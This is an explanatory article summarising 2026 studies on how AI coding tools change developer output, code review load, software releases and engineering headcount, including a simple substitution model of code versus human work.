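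*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI. This is compatible with Challenger's much higher figure of 21%, because Challenger counts jobs, not firms, and a few very large employers can account for many of them.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

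The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46.

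The true effect could be smaller, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods also put the average gain from adoption at only 14% and 18%, with weak statistical support. He and colleagues think those methods attribute too much of the growth to general trends at the company. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits.

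The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. This is reassuring but does not prove quality, since a bad change can cause an outage or make later work harder without anybody reversing it.

Checking the code became the difficult part. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while AI systems reviewed most pull requests. A company that cuts engineers because code is now written faster may be cutting people it needs to review that code.

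The gains were also much larger in new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022. The estimate for older codebases was 12%, which could have been chance. Much of the software behind Facebook and Windows predates 2022, so managers at Meta and Microsoft would have been unwise to assume the average gain across all their code.

The tools cost far less than the people using them. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on its main coding agent, or about $10,300 a year. The $400,000 assumed earlier for one job at Meta would cover a year's use by about 39 developers. So if Meta cut jobs to pay for AI, its programmers' use of such tools is unlikely to be the reason. The servers it was buying to build and run its own models cost far more.

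### From lines of code to finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers' work past the pull request and closer to a finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a non-adopter from the current year might have been using AI privately.

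Researchers found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many developers using AI would produce as much as 100 did before.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI, if before = 100 | Developers needed for the old amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,730 | 6 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 280 | 36 |
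| Pull requests | 250 | 40 |
| Projects worked on | 150 | 67 |
| Releases | 130 | 77 |

A manager who counted lines of code could conclude that six people can do the work of a hundred, but if she counted releases, she would conclude that it takes 77. In Meta's internal figures for June, code changes also grew much faster than new features.

Even released software may not be worth much. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps but no increase in use of these apps during their first three months. Either many of the new apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

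The figures come mostly from public code, so they leave out most of the private software that a company like Meta writes. The researchers could also judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. But a large company probably doesn't turn a bigger share of its new code into products than these developers did, because it has more people to consult and more systems to avoid breaking.

### Why more output can mean fewer engineers or more

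Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to do some of the steps, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that a lot more of one makes up for very little of the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one step and equal weights:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

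The exponent comes from the elasticity, since 1 − (1 ÷ 0.25) = −3. Code, human work and output all start at 1.

| Code | Human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.47 |

With 2.8 times as much code, output rises 24%. Unlimited code would add little more, but 20% more human work would bring the total increase to 47%. So a company that already has plenty of AI-written code might do better to add reviewers than to dismiss programmers, at least if those programmers can review code.

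The number of engineers a company needs also depends on how much software it wants. Suppose 100 engineers release 100 features a year, and AI lets each of them release 30% more. If the company still wants 100 features, it needs 77 engineers. If it wants 130, it needs all 100. If lower costs lead it to want 150, it has to hire about 15 more. Crane and Soto make this point about the whole economy, and think demand is more likely to grow in the long run, once businesses have time to develop new products.

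Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer considers smaller teams an obvious first step for managers. A company can then move people to the stages that delay releases, or keep all its developers and run more teams on more projects. A company can therefore adopt small teams like Meta's pods without shrinking.

Studies of output can show whether a layoff was feasible. A 30% gain in releases per engineer would more than make up for a 10% cut like Meta's, but a company with that gain could also keep everyone and release 30% more. If it makes the cut anyway, its managers may have run out of features worth building, may want to spend the salaries on servers, or may have had too many engineers before the tools arrived. The number of releases can't show which reason applies, because it would be the same in each case.
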